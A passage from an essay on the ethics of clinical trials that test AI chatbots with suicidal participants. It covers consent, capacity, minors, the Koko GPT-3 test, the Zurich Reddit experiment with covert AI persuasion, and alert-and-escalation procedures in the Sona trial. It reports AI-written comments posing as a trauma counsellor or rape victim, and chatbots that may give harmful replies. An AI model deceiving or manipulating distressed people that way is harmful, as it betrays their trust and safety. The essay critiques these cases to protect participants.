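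| 2. Passive ideation | People who have wished to be dead in the past month but have not thought of killing themselves | A review of every worrying conversation from step 1, an interview with a clinician at entry, and more frequent questions about suicidal thoughts |
| 3. Active ideation | People who have thought of killing themselves in the past month and are in treatment | The agreement of the person's own clinician, a way to reach that clinician quickly, and staff who can suspend the assistant at any hour |

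People who have just attempted suicide, or who have a suicide plan and intend to carry it out, should get treatment before anyone invites them to test software.

Step 1 admits only people with past risk, but it is still risky. A history of suicidal thoughts or attempts is among the strongest known predictors of later ones, and the body dysmorphic disorder trial shows that some participants will get worse after they join. Before opening each step, researchers should therefore be ready for the problems of the next one. Even in Step 1, they need staff who know what to do when a participant reports active suicidal thoughts.

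The PHQ-9 item on suicidal thoughts can't distinguish passive from active ideation, so *Effects of Mobile App–Based Intervention for Depression in Middle-Aged and Older Adults* used a second questionnaire. Anyone who scored 1 or more on the item answered further questions about suicide, and the researchers excluded and referred only those with active ideation. The extra questions take a few minutes and avoid turning away people who have only wished to be dead.

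A checklist by Sander and colleagues recommends making crisis plans for people with moderate or severe suicidal thoughts, and encouraging those with severe thoughts to seek other treatment during the trial. It also recommends offering the same help to the comparison group. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that researchers running trials with looser entry rules ask about suicidal thoughts more often and set alerts to trigger at a lower score.

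Step 3 requires participants to have a clinician, which reverses a common rule. Both the body dysmorphic disorder trial and the student chatbot study excluded people in therapy, partly because it is hard to tell whether the therapy or the software helped. For people with active suicidal thoughts, the protection a therapist provides justifies some loss of clarity, and random assignment can balance therapy between the groups. However, the results will describe people who have a clinician. They may not apply to people who have told only the assistant about their suicidal thoughts, and those people may be in more danger. Researchers could later admit people without a clinician by providing one for the length of the trial.

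People independent of the developer should decide when to move to the next step, because a developer may want to hurry, or to stay at step 1 indefinitely and advertise the good results. The trial plan should state what evidence is needed to move to each step and what the developer may claim in the meantime. A lack of reported harm is not enough by itself to justify moving on, since a small group may have been lucky. Reviewers should also read the conversations in which participants mentioned death or hopelessness, and check that staff reached the people they tried to call.

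Researchers may also find that their first entry rule doesn't fit the people who apply. *The evaluation of a brief ICBT program with therapist support*, a Swedish pilot for people with gambling problems, at first excluded anyone with any suicidal ideation. Almost all the first participants had had suicidal thoughts at some point, so the researchers got permission from the ethics authority to exclude only people with active plans. That was a sensible correction, though it meant the trial could admit people at nearly the highest risk. A short survey of likely applicants beforehand would have revealed the problem.

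Graded entry is slow, and if a new model replaces the old one between steps 1 and 2, the evidence from step 1 is about the old model. Keeping the old model for the whole trial would solve this, but the results might be out of date by the time they were published. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the simulated tests after every update, and to return to step 1 with a small group if the assistant's replies to people in distress have changed noticeably.

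## Obtaining consent from people in distress

An applicant who meets a trial's entry criteria must still give valid consent. Researchers must provide the facts that matter to the decision, and the applicant must understand those facts, be capable of using them to decide, and be free from pressure to say yes. An applicant may take in nothing from a complete consent form, or may understand it perfectly and sign only because they need the money. With suicidal applicants, ethics boards tend to worry most about whether they are capable of deciding, but in a trial of an AI assistant, it is often harder to give them the right information.

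### Suicidal thoughts and the capacity to decide

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* (Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen, 2013) describes an influential model that divides capacity into four abilities. An interviewer could test each ability with a question about the trial.

| Ability | A question for an applicant to a chatbot trial |
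|---|---|
| Understanding the facts | What will happen if you tell the assistant that you plan to kill yourself? |
| Appreciating what they mean for oneself | Could the assistant give *you* a harmful answer, and would that matter to you? |
| Reasoning with them | What are your reasons for joining, and what might put you off? |
| Expressing a choice | Do you want to take part? |

Suicidal thoughts don't by themselves remove any of the abilities a person needs to consent to research. A person can wish to be dead and still explain accurately what a study involves and why they want to join. Hindmarch and colleagues found two studies that tested depressed people's capacity to consent to research. In one, 26 outpatients averaged 23.3 out of 26 for understanding, 4.9 out of 6 for appreciation and 6.5 out of 8 for reasoning. In the other, most of the 20 hospital patients, who had much more severe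 symptoms, also scored in the highest range. Both samples were small, and the researchers selected people for depression rather than suicidal thoughts.

Decisions about treatment are a greater concern. In one study in the review, 31% of 67 depressed inpatients lacked the capacity to make them. The ability most affected was appreciation. A depressed patient may correctly repeat that a treatment helps most people but be unable to believe that it could help them.

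The ethicist Carl Elliott argued that a severely depressed person may appreciate a risk and not care about it. This is a serious problem with suicidal applicants, since someone who wants to die may not mind if a chatbot makes their death more likely. But many suicidal people have mixed feelings, and some will join a trial because they hope to feel better. An interviewer can ask applicants whether it would matter to them if the assistant made them worse. Anyone who says they hope it does needs care and should not be enrolled.

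*The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients* (Olié, Catanzaro and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence against presuming capacity. The researchers interviewed 60 depressed patients in French hospitals, 33 of whom had attempted suicide at some time. Those 33 had a median reasoning score of 4 out of 8, compared with 7 for the others. They were also more depressed, but their reasoning and appreciation scores remained lower after adjustment for the severity of depression.

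These results call for caution because the questions concerned treatment rather than research, and the study compared people by past suicide attempts, not current suicidal thoughts. The psychiatrist who scored capacity also asked about past attempts, so the answers could have influenced the scores. Olié and colleagues classed 60% of the patients as impaired in understanding, but the cut-off was 5 out of 6 and the median score was 4.6, so many probably missed it narrowly. The researchers also accepted written consent from all 60 patients to take part in the study. The findings are a good reason to check the capacity of people who have attempted suicide, but not to assume that they lack it.

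### Checking capacity and checking it again

The usual tool for research is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research, a semi-structured interview that scores these abilities. It has no pass mark, so the interviewer has to judge how much capacity is enough. *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people* notes a general consensus that riskier studies require greater capacity. For a trial limited to people whose suicidal thoughts are in the past, a few questions like those in the table may be enough. For people with active suicidal thoughts, a clinician independent of the trial should conduct the full interview. Ticking a box on a website does not show that a person has the capacity to consent.

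Researchers should explain the study again before rejecting someone who gives a wrong answer. In a study by Hindmarch and colleagues, scores rose somewhat among 40 inpatients after staff explained a proposed treatment, whether the explanation was standard or expanded. Some of that rise may have come from hearing the questions a second time, but explaining again takes little effort.

*Sustaining remission of psychotic depression* describes a drug trial that shows how researchers can handle changes in a patient's capacity to consent. Patients who lacked capacity could enter the first phase, in which everyone knew which treatment they were getting, if they agreed and a surrogate decision-maker consented for them. To enter the randomised phase, they had to be well enough to consent for themselves. Surrogate consent made sense there because the patients needed treatment anyway. It is much harder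 to justify for a software test, and an applicant who lacks capacity can usually wait to take part. Hindmarch and colleagues cite evidence that, after a month in hospital, patients with depression were more likely to regain capacity than patients with schizophrenia and related disorders.

Suicidal thoughts fluctuate, so checking a participant's capacity to consent only at enrolment is not enough for a trial that lasts months. Researchers should repeat the check after a suicidal crisis or a hospital admission, and whenever a participant seems confused about what the study is. They should not ask someone in crisis to reconsider a consent form. The person needs help first, and researchers can suspend access to the assistant until the participant can decide whether to continue.

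### What an AI trial has to disclose

Any consent form should cover the purpose of the study, what participants will do, the risks and possible benefits, and the right to leave. When a study uses a language model, participants should also be told that they are not talking to a human and how the researchers will collect, store and use their data, according to *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2026). Mohammadi and colleagues report that the consent form in the Iranian study of AI psychiatric interviews also explained that the interviewer was neither a therapist nor a physician. People at risk of suicide need more information than this.

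People in distress need to know that the assistant can give harmful answers. "The assistant may make mistakes" is too vague, because it could refer to a wrong date. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent statement warned that information might be inaccurate, and participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory went through a structured correction before they left. That can correct a false belief, but it comes too late for someone who has read a cruel reply alone at night, so researchers have to warn people beforehand and tell them what to do if they receive one.

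Bermudez Schettino and colleagues cite a concern that people who know they are talking to an AI may react to their opinion of AI instead of to the conversation. This matters less in a test of an AI assistant, because people who use ChatGPT outside a study also know it is an AI.

The product may also change during the study. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that slipped arguments about universal basic income into ordinary conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to that version had encountered the topic, so the researchers gave everyone an economics news story and suggested conversation topics. Those changes were mild, but a chatbot switched to a new language model could respond quite differently to someone who mentions suicide. The consent form should specify which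 changes researchers may make without asking and which will require new consent.

Participants should also know who reads their conversations, and when. Velez and colleagues used software that alerted the team to unsafe exchanges and a dashboard that displayed transcripts. A participant may assume that someone is always watching, or that nobody is, and either mistake could be dangerous. Researchers should ask separately for permission to reuse stored conversations.

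Finally, the form must explain what will lead to a call, and to whom. Some participants in the trial of the chatbot Sona were surprised when a counsellor contacted them, so a general statement about "safety procedures" is not enough. A notice for a trial of this kind might read:

> This is a research study, not treatment. You will be talking to a computer program. We don't know whether it helps people who have thoughts of suicide, and it could make some people feel worse. It can give harmful answers. It might miss that you are in danger, agree that things are hopeless, or tell you something unsafe. If a reply upsets you, stop and call the number on your screen. A person will answer at any hour. We may repair small faults during the study. If we replace the program or change how it responds to people in distress, we will pause your access and ask whether you want to continue. Software checks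 every message for signs of danger, but it can miss them. A study clinician reads the messages it flags between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. and may not see messages sent at night until morning. If you write that you are thinking about killing yourself, a clinician will call you when they see the message. If we think you may act soon and we can't reach you, we will call the person you have named. We will send an ambulance or the police only if we believe your life is in immediate danger and we have no other way to help in time. Telling us about suicidal thoughts will not reduce your payment. You can stop using the program at any time and keep what you have earned.

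Each promise in a consent notice has to match what the trial can do. A notice that offers a call by 8 a.m. is harmful if the clinic closes at weekends. Researchers should also ask people who have had suicidal thoughts to read a draft, then check that these readers can explain in their own words who would call them and why.

### When participants mistake a test for treatment

Even after a clear notice, people may still believe that a study exists to help them personally. Researchers call this the therapeutic misconception. Someone who thinks they are in treatment may put up with a bad experience or stop looking for other help.

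The evidence from studies of digital tools is indirect but worrying. In the German study of phone surveys, one man reported through the app that he was highly suicidal, although the researchers had told participants that nobody would monitor their answers. His interview doesn't establish that he expected a response, but it shows why researchers can't treat a signed form as proof that someone understood it.

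The Iranian study may have encouraged the misconception. Mohammadi and colleagues promised participants in the consent form that they would receive an analytical report after the study, but didn't return individual reports during the study. Of the 101 people whose interviews they analysed, 65 said they had no professional diagnosis, and psychologists judged that 21 of those 65 transcripts supported a diagnosis. A person in that position could reasonably have treated the interview as a chance to find out what was wrong. Researchers should not offer anything that resembles clinical care unless they can deliver it.

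Telling participants exactly what help they will get and when it will end is more honest than saying "this is not treatment," because a trial with clinicians on call does provide some care. Researchers can also ask participants partway through what they think the assistant is for, and correct them if necessary.

### Payment and pressure

Payment can put pressure on people who need money, and people in distress may be out of work or in debt. The way researchers pay also affects what participants do. Velez and colleagues gave people $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations with the chatbot. Participants averaged about 64 conversations over the eight weeks, or eight a week, and we can't tell how many they would have had without payment. That scheme suited a study of political persuasion, but in a trial with suicidal participants, it would pay people to keep using an assistant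 that was making them worse. Researchers should instead pay for completed questionnaires, including those from participants who report that they have stopped using the assistant.

Unpaid research favours people with time to spare. The Iranian study offered no money, and 88 of its 101 participants held a bachelor's or master's degree, though recruitment through universities probably explains much of this. Neither study shows that payment makes people ignore risks, so there is little reason to treat a modest fee as improper. A fee that depends on staying in the trial or giving a particular answer is a bigger danger.

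### Hiding suicidal thoughts

An applicant may deny suicidal thoughts to avoid exclusion, and a participant may deny them to avoid a call or a visit from the police. Much of the evidence comes from the fears of researchers who run online trials and from the German interviewee who hid his feelings from his husband. Concealment clearly happens, but these accounts can't show how often.

Some trials make participants more likely to hide danger because an honest answer costs them money, as in the Canadian web portal protocol. That penalty is easier to remove than the fear of rescue, because participants who are told what leads to a rescue call also learn how to avoid one. Keeping the rules secret would be worse, since participants would discover them when someone came to their door, and others who heard about it might never join. An anonymous questionnaire at the end of the trial could ask participants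 whether they had held anything back, which would give researchers at least a rough idea of how much danger they had missed.

### Permission and assent for minors

In research that the US Department of Health and Human Services conducts or supports, a child normally takes part only if a parent gives permission and the child assents. Assent means actively agreeing, so a child who just doesn't object has not assented. The ethics board decides whether the children in a study are capable of assent, considering their age, maturity and psychological state. One parent's permission can be enough if the study poses minimal risk or may benefit the child directly. A riskier study without such a benefit generally needs permission from both parents. A board can let parents overrule a child's refusal only if the study offers an important health benefit that is not available elsewhere, which an untested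 chatbot would rarely do.

A board can waive parental permission if requiring it would not reasonably protect the children. The rules give neglected or abused children as an example. Researchers must then provide another suitable protection, such as an independent adult who looks after the child's interests. A board can also use the general waiver of consent, which requires that the study pose minimal risk and be impracticable without the waiver. If the law lets a minor consent alone to the treatment or procedure being studied, the federal rules don't count that minor as a child. Some states let teenagers consent to certain kinds of mental health care, but talking to an experimental chatbot probably would not qualify.

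Asking a parent for permission to enroll a suicidal teenager may reveal thoughts the teenager has told nobody about, possibly to the person causing the distress. But a parent is often the person best placed to stay with the teenager and remove dangerous items from the home. If a review board waives parental permission, another responsible adult should still know that the teenager is taking part. Researchers should explain plainly in the assent form when they would tell a parent anyway.

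These requirements take time, and a mistake could injure a child. An adult tester can claim to be 14 and start a conversation in minutes, without exposing any child to the reply. Many tests of how assistants treat teenagers therefore use adults who pose as them, or scenarios that clinicians have written. Such tests can prove that an assistant gives dangerous advice to a user who says they are 14, but not whether a real 14-year-old would reveal their age, believe the advice or act on it. Tests with adults posing as teenagers should come first, but research with minors on this subject is also possible, since researchers have repeatedly screened children as young as eight for suicidal thoughts.

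### Koko and GPT-3

Koko is a non-profit service where strangers give each other emotional support. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to help support about 4,000 people. Morris told Gizmodo that GPT-3 drafted replies, which the person offering support could edit, send or reject.

The test covered about 30,000 messages. Recipients rated the AI-assisted ones significantly higher than messages people had written alone, and response times halved, according to the announcement quoted in New England Psychologist's *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*. The ratings overstate the quality of the software's writing, because helpers could discard its bad drafts before anyone saw them. They also don't measure whether anyone felt better the next day. Morris withdrew the feature, writing that "simulated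 empathy feels weird, empty" and that the feature stopped working once people learned a machine had helped.

Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived people in distress. Morris called this a misunderstanding and told Gizmodo that Koko explained the feature when people signed up, and that each message carried a note saying it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". New Scientist updated its report, *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023), after he clarified the details. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he also believed that the test was exempt from informed consent requirements. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* adds that he considered the standard user agreement sufficient. Critics objected that the subject was too sensitive for this approach and that no independent board appeared to have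 reviewed the test.

If Morris's account is right, the charge that Koko used AI secretly is unfair. He may also have been right about the law, because the Common Rule does not cover most privately funded tests. But people don't consent to research by receiving a labeled message. The label shows that software helped write the message, but not that someone is comparing the results, and readers see it only when the reply arrives, too late to decline. The helpers could choose whether to use the bot, but the people asking for help, who were probably more vulnerable, had no comparable choice. Koko could have asked them beforehand whether they would accept AI-assisted replies as part of a test, and sent ordinary replies to those who said no.

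### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

The Reddit forum r/changemyview has 3.8 million members, who post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there to test whether language models could change people's minds. They tried to launch 34 accounts, but Reddit hid the posts of 21 within two weeks, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025).

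For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess a user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. Its instructions falsely stated that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported. The accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal, professional or social identity.

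The researchers argued that telling people would have made the study unfeasible, since nobody warns the targets of real manipulation. They said the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments, and that they had checked every comment for harm before it appeared, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). They also said the university's ethics committee had approved their approach. The university, however, said its committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had given the researchers nonbinding advice to justify the method better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules.

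Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, set out useful conditions for research without consent in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The study should carry only everyday risks, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the value of the knowledge should outweigh the drawbacks. Researchers must tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Research within a community also needs permission from the people responsible for it.

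The Zurich experiment fails on at least two of these points. Hurst thought the false trauma therapist probably meant the experiment was not low-risk, though she admitted she might not have foreseen this as a reviewer. The researchers also contacted the moderators only after the experiment ended. The moderators said they would have refused, but an expected refusal is a reason to redesign a study, not to avoid asking. The manual checks offer little reassurance, because they evidently let the invented rape victim through.

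The university at first told the moderators that the risks were "minimal" and that the findings were too important to suppress. The lead researcher received a formal warning, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. They later apologised, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The university promised stricter reviews but said it was not responsible because the lead researcher had left before the experiment began. Forum members could not know whom to hold to account, which a consent form is partly meant to tell them.

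### What researchers can withhold

Researchers can disclose only part of a study's design when they ask for consent. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), an approved study of persuasion, people agreed to take part and were warned about contentious content, but learned only afterwards that they had been talking to a language model. Velez and colleagues told people that they might see persuasive information, but not what the topic was or which version of the chatbot would try to persuade them.

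The study by Velez and colleagues also partially tests the Zurich researchers' defence. Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that the warning may have made participants more alert to covert persuasion. But everyone had agreed to the same conditions, and the open conversation still had a substantial effect, so consent didn't make people impossible to persuade. An experiment with consent can answer much of the same question, though it can't exactly reproduce secret manipulation.

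In a trial with suicidal participants, researchers can reasonably withhold which of two versions of an assistant someone is using, provided the person knows there are two and agrees not to be told which. They shouldn't withhold that participants are talking to a machine, that it may give harmful replies, or that something they disclose could lead to someone visiting their home. Participants need those facts to protect themselves during the trial. An explanation afterwards may come too late for someone who has trusted a dangerous reply, even though it can correct a mistaken opinion about a subject like basic income.

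## Watching for danger during a trial and responding to it

When a trial participant reports suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire or a message to the assistant, software usually alerts a member of staff, who tries to contact the participant. If they reach the participant, they assess the risk and help write a safety plan, a short list of ways to cope and people to call when suicidal thoughts return. They call for emergency help if they can't keep the person safe in any other way. A failure at any step can leave the participant alone with the assistant. In the largest chatbot trial to describe these steps in detail, the most common failure was that participants didn't answer when staff tried to contact them.

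### The Sona trial

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* describes that trial, in which Glasner and colleagues studied the chatbot Sona. They recruited two groups of American adults through online research panels, one in April 2026 and one in July. The researchers include company staff, and the safety procedure they evaluated is part of the product, so their conclusion that it is feasible deserves some caution, though many of the figures they published are unflattering.

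Every participant completed the PHQ-9 in the app. Anyone who scored 1 or more on item 9, about thoughts of death or self-harm, immediately saw a notice that the team would contact them, along with details of the 988 crisis line. At the same time, an alert appeared in the counsellors' channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The first counsellor to take the case marked the alert with an eyes emoji so that colleagues knew someone was dealing with it. The counsellor then phoned the participant. If nobody answered, the team emailed a list of crisis services and called up to three more times over the next three days.

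For the second group, the researchers added text messages and another source of alerts. After each conversation with Sona, a language model (Claude Opus 4.7) read the transcript and raised an alert if it found evidence of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or imminent harm to someone else.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| Positive on item 9 at the start | 81 (13%) | 133 (20.5%) |
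| People who set off at least one alert | 81 | 172 |
| Average time from alert to first contact attempt | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Alerted people whom staff reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| People who completed a risk assessment | 22 | 53 |
| People with suicidal thoughts at the time of the assessment | 0 | 1 |

The researchers recorded no undelivered alerts, and counsellors usually acted quickly. However, the researchers could calculate the delay for only 91 of the second group's 284 alerts, so the average delay may not be typical. Counsellors never reached 155 of the 253 people who set off an alert.

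### What each signal misses

Everyone answers the same questions on a questionnaire, but only at set times, and suicidal thoughts can change within hours. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of suicidal ideation and behavior in trials*, a talk for trial researchers, the psychologist Evan Kleiman describes repeated phone surveys in which about a third of answers differed by a standard deviation from the one the same person had given four to eight hours earlier. Sona's users completed the PHQ-9 at the start and again after 30 days, so it could have missed a great deal in between. In the second group, 39 of the 172 people who set off an alert had not screened positive at the start.

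The monitoring software analyzed each transcript only after the conversation had ended. Someone who described a suicide plan in the first minute and kept talking for an hour would have spent that hour with only the chatbot. The 11-minute average doesn't include this delay because it is measured from when the software detects the risk. During the delay, participants depended on Sona, which was instructed to respond to direct disclosures and to ask about safety when indirect signs, such as hopelessness and giving away possessions, appeared together.

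Clinicians looked for missed cases by rereading conversations with participants who had already screened positive or set off an alert, and found none. But they did not reread conversations with the other 478 people in the second group, which would include anyone the software had missed completely. Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how often the software missed a disclosure.

### How many alerts are true

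The researchers also tested the detector on conversations that four clinical experts had labelled. These came from *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether language models recognise seven kinds of crisis, including suicidal ideation, domestic violence and child abuse. The detector raised an alert for all 58 conversations with ongoing active suicidal ideation, and raised two false alarms among 309 conversations with no crisis or warning sign, a rate of about 0.65%.

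These are excellent results, but they don't tell a trial team how many of its alerts will be true. That also depends on how common active ideation is:

share of alerts that are true = (*p* × *s*) ÷ [(*p* × *s*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

Here *p* is the share of conversations that contain active ideation, *s* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the false-alarm rate. With *s* = 58/58 and *f* = 2/309, the results for 100,000 conversations are:

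| Conversations with active ideation | True alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 641 | 61% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 647 | 13% |

The detector is equally good in both rows, but the second row has a tenth as many real cases. OpenAI's estimate of how many users are suicidal is uncertain for the same reason.

Both percentages are rough because they rest on only two false alarms. The actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.3%, which would put the share of true alerts between 31% and 83% in the first row and between 4% and 33% in the second. The detector could also miss up to about 6% of real cases, even though it caught all 58 in the test. The 309 comparison conversations were clear-cut, whereas real users joke about dying, grieve for relatives and talk about suicide attempts from years ago.

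*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week pilot study of another chatbot, a prototype from Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH. The researchers deliberately made the detector highly sensitive, and 10 of the 125 adults in the study (8%) set off an alert. A clinician read each flagged transcript within two hours and decided that none of the ten needed a call. Five alerts concerned possible self-harm, but those participants had mentioned death in connection with panic attacks or loved ones, or had described feeling like a burden, without having suicidal thoughts. The researchers had excluded anyone with thoughts of death or self-harm in the previous two weeks, so false alarms were likely.

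Having a clinician read the transcript first spares participants needless phone calls. Two hours is a long time to wait when participants are at higher risk, but someone on duty can read a flagged passage in a few minutes.

### Getting hold of people

Sona's counsellors reached 42% of alerted people in the second group, compared with 31% in the first. Text messages may not explain all of the difference, because people in the second group could set off several alerts, which gave counsellors more chances to reach them. Counsellors made contact after 98 of the second group's 284 alerts, or 35%, compared with 31% in the first group, so the improvement per alert was small.

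Texting still seems worth offering. It accounted for 28 of the 98 successful contacts, while phone calls accounted for 58. Kleiman also reports, from experience rather than a study, that people are much more likely to respond to texts than to calls. Of the 56 people in the first group who received only an email, only two acknowledged it.

Other trials have reached a larger share of the people who set off alerts. *Suicide risk and REDCap* describes a trial called FAAST, in which staff made contact after 38 of 55 alerts (69%). Only 18 alerts led to contact on the first attempt, about the same rate as Sona's counsellors achieved in total, so repeated attempts more than doubled the number of successful contacts. In the body dysmorphic disorder trial, Jaroszewski and colleagues reached all but one of the 11 people who set off alerts. Those participants already had a coach who phoned and messaged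 them, while Sona's came from online panels and had no reason to recognise the caller. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference, but a short introductory call at enrolment would be easy to try. It would also reveal wrong phone numbers before staff needed them to respond to an alert.

Many of the people Sona's counsellors couldn't reach kept using Sona after their alerts. In the first group, 48 of the 56 had a total of 444 more conversations, and in the second, 55 of the 99 had 546. The team could therefore have contacted these people through the app but made little use of it, though Glasner and colleagues rightly warn that using the app doesn't show that someone is safe. The app could have asked them to choose a time for a call or offered a text conversation with a counsellor, and the researchers suggest that future studies try prompts like these.

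Seven participants who had set off an alert and heard from a clinician gave interviews about the alerts. They appreciated hearing from a person, and one said, "I felt like people were concerned about me". But several were surprised, including some who remembered the notice that a clinician might contact them. One had expected an automated message. Another felt uneasy about giving an emergency contact's number to someone "who called me out of the blue". They suggested a separate page at sign-up and an estimate of how soon a call would come. The interviews didn't include people who ignored the calls, so they don't cover what those people thought of them.

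Limited hours of cover are another weakness. The app gave the first group the PHQ-9 only between 8 a.m. and 7:30 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, when counsellors were available. The second group had cover day and night, but only five days a week. As a result, just 3 of the second group's 234 questionnaire alerts came at a weekend. Researchers can't schedule conversations this way, and 8 of the 50 conversation alerts (16%) came at weekends. Glasner and colleagues judged staffing adequate, but they don't give separate response times for the weekend alerts. The longest recorded delay was 58 minutes, so either someone responded promptly outside working hours or the average excludes the weekend alerts.

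Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that use of another chatbot, Therabot, rose at times associated with feeling unwell, such as the middle of the night. A trial team that offers an assistant at 3 a.m. on a Sunday should have someone awake to answer its alerts, or tell participants plainly that no one will be.

### Assessing the risk

Once counsellors reached someone, they used the ASQ, the short screening tool with a fifth question about current suicidal thoughts. In the first group, 22 people agreed to answer, and 15 said no to all four initial questions, although all had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on the PHQ-9. In the second group, 30 of 71 assessments were negative.

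Some of these discrepancies are probably genuine, because item 9 also picks up self-harm without any wish to die. But both instruments include a question about wanting to be dead, so some people may have written on a form what they wouldn't tell a stranger on the phone. A negative answer is therefore not enough reason to stop monitoring someone.

A low-risk rating doesn't establish that someone is safe. *How the risk of suicide and non-suicidal self-injury is assessed* (Hudson, Read-Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 national enquiry which found that 82% of people who died by suicide had been rated as low or no risk in short-term assessments. The ratings can still be useful, because if clinicians rate nearly everyone as low risk, most deaths will occur in that group even if each person in it is safer than someone rated high. But a trial team needs to keep checking on people after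 a reassuring assessment.

In Sona's second group, 172 people set off an alert. Counsellors reached 73 of them, 24 had a fuller safety assessment, and 15 made a safety plan. Not everyone who set off an alert needed a plan, and 44 of the 73 were already receiving mental health support. For people in this position, Glasner and colleagues suggest that contacting their own clinician may be better than calling emergency services, if that is safe. It would also be sensible to write the safety plan at enrolment, before anyone needs it, as Chen and colleagues did in their study of phone surveys in China.

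### The acute case

Across both groups, one participant told a counsellor that they were having current suicidal thoughts. They had first set off an alert at the start of the trial, but the team couldn't reach them by phone, email or text. A month later, the follow-up questionnaire set off another alert. The participant again didn't answer the phone, but they replied to text messages and said they had made concrete plans.

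The participant declined a fuller assessment and a safety plan. The counsellor tried the emergency contact but couldn't reach them, then asked the county's mental health crisis service for a welfare check, a visit to see whether someone is safe. The service coordinated with the local police, who met the participant in person. The participant denied suicidal intent and received information about local services, and the police did not take them to an emergency department. The crisis service then followed up.

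Glasner and colleagues present this as a case that the procedure handled appropriately, which is fair for the second alert. But the first alert led to no contact for a month, and nobody knows how much danger the participant was in during that time. What the participant told the police is also hard to interpret, since someone who wants officers to leave has a reason to deny being suicidal.

One acute case among the 75 people assessed gives a rate of about 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. That range is based only on people who answered a counsellor and agreed to an assessment, so it may not apply to the 155 people who were never reached, some of whom may have been avoiding the call.

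### The harms of unwanted rescue

A welfare check can save a life, but it can also frighten or humiliate someone, reveal their suicidal thoughts to neighbours or family, or end in violence. In *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (Nock, Kleiman and colleagues, 2020), exactly half of the experts surveyed said researchers should request a welfare check through 911 for a participant at high risk. Some thought it should be a last resort, and pointed out that people from racial and ethnic minorities in the United States face much higher rates of force and death when the police are involved.

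Contacting relatives has risks too. In Chen and colleagues' study, if a participant with a high-risk answer did not respond within 15 minutes, the team contacted the participant's parents. That could bring help quickly, but it could also reveal the participant's possible risk to their parents when the participant had only been in the shower.

Fear of such responses leads people to hide that they are in danger. *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Knorr and Ammerman, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on how often this happens. Knorr and Ammerman surveyed 94 American adults who had just completed three phone surveys a day for a month and who had all had active suicidal thoughts in the six months before joining. If someone rated such thoughts at 3 or more out of 5 in a phone survey, a researcher tried to contact them within 12 hours, usually by phone. Of the 81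 people who remembered having suicidal thoughts during a survey, 48 (59%) said they had denied or understated them at least once, and 26 had done so repeatedly.

Among those who had considered hiding or understating their thoughts, 70% to 80% didn't want the researchers to contact them. At least half feared a welfare check, and about a third feared being put in hospital against their will. The researchers had explained that survey answers alone would not lead to a police visit and that nothing more would happen if a participant missed their calls. The researchers never asked for a welfare check during the study. These results suggest that clear consent forms, though still necessary, don't remove these fears.

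The calls had little measurable effect. Knorr and Ammerman's team completed 78 calls with 33 people. When someone had reported unusually strong suicidal thoughts, their next score averaged 4.95 after a call and 5.22 without one, on a scale from 4 to 20. Few people would notice such a difference, and the researchers did not assign calls at random, so something else may explain it. People who had been in a good mood reported less positive feeling after a call than at similar times without one. Looking back, though, about 68% of those who had a call thought it had reduced their suicidal thinking at least a little. The surveys were hours apart, so they could have missed brief relief.

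Researchers also can't assume that lower scores after a call mean the call helped. *Intervening on high risk responses* gives two other explanations: participants may report lower scores to avoid another call, or their scores may be returning to normal after an unusually bad moment. In that study, adolescents were more likely than adults to lower a rating of suicidal intent from above the danger threshold to below it after seeing an automatic message.

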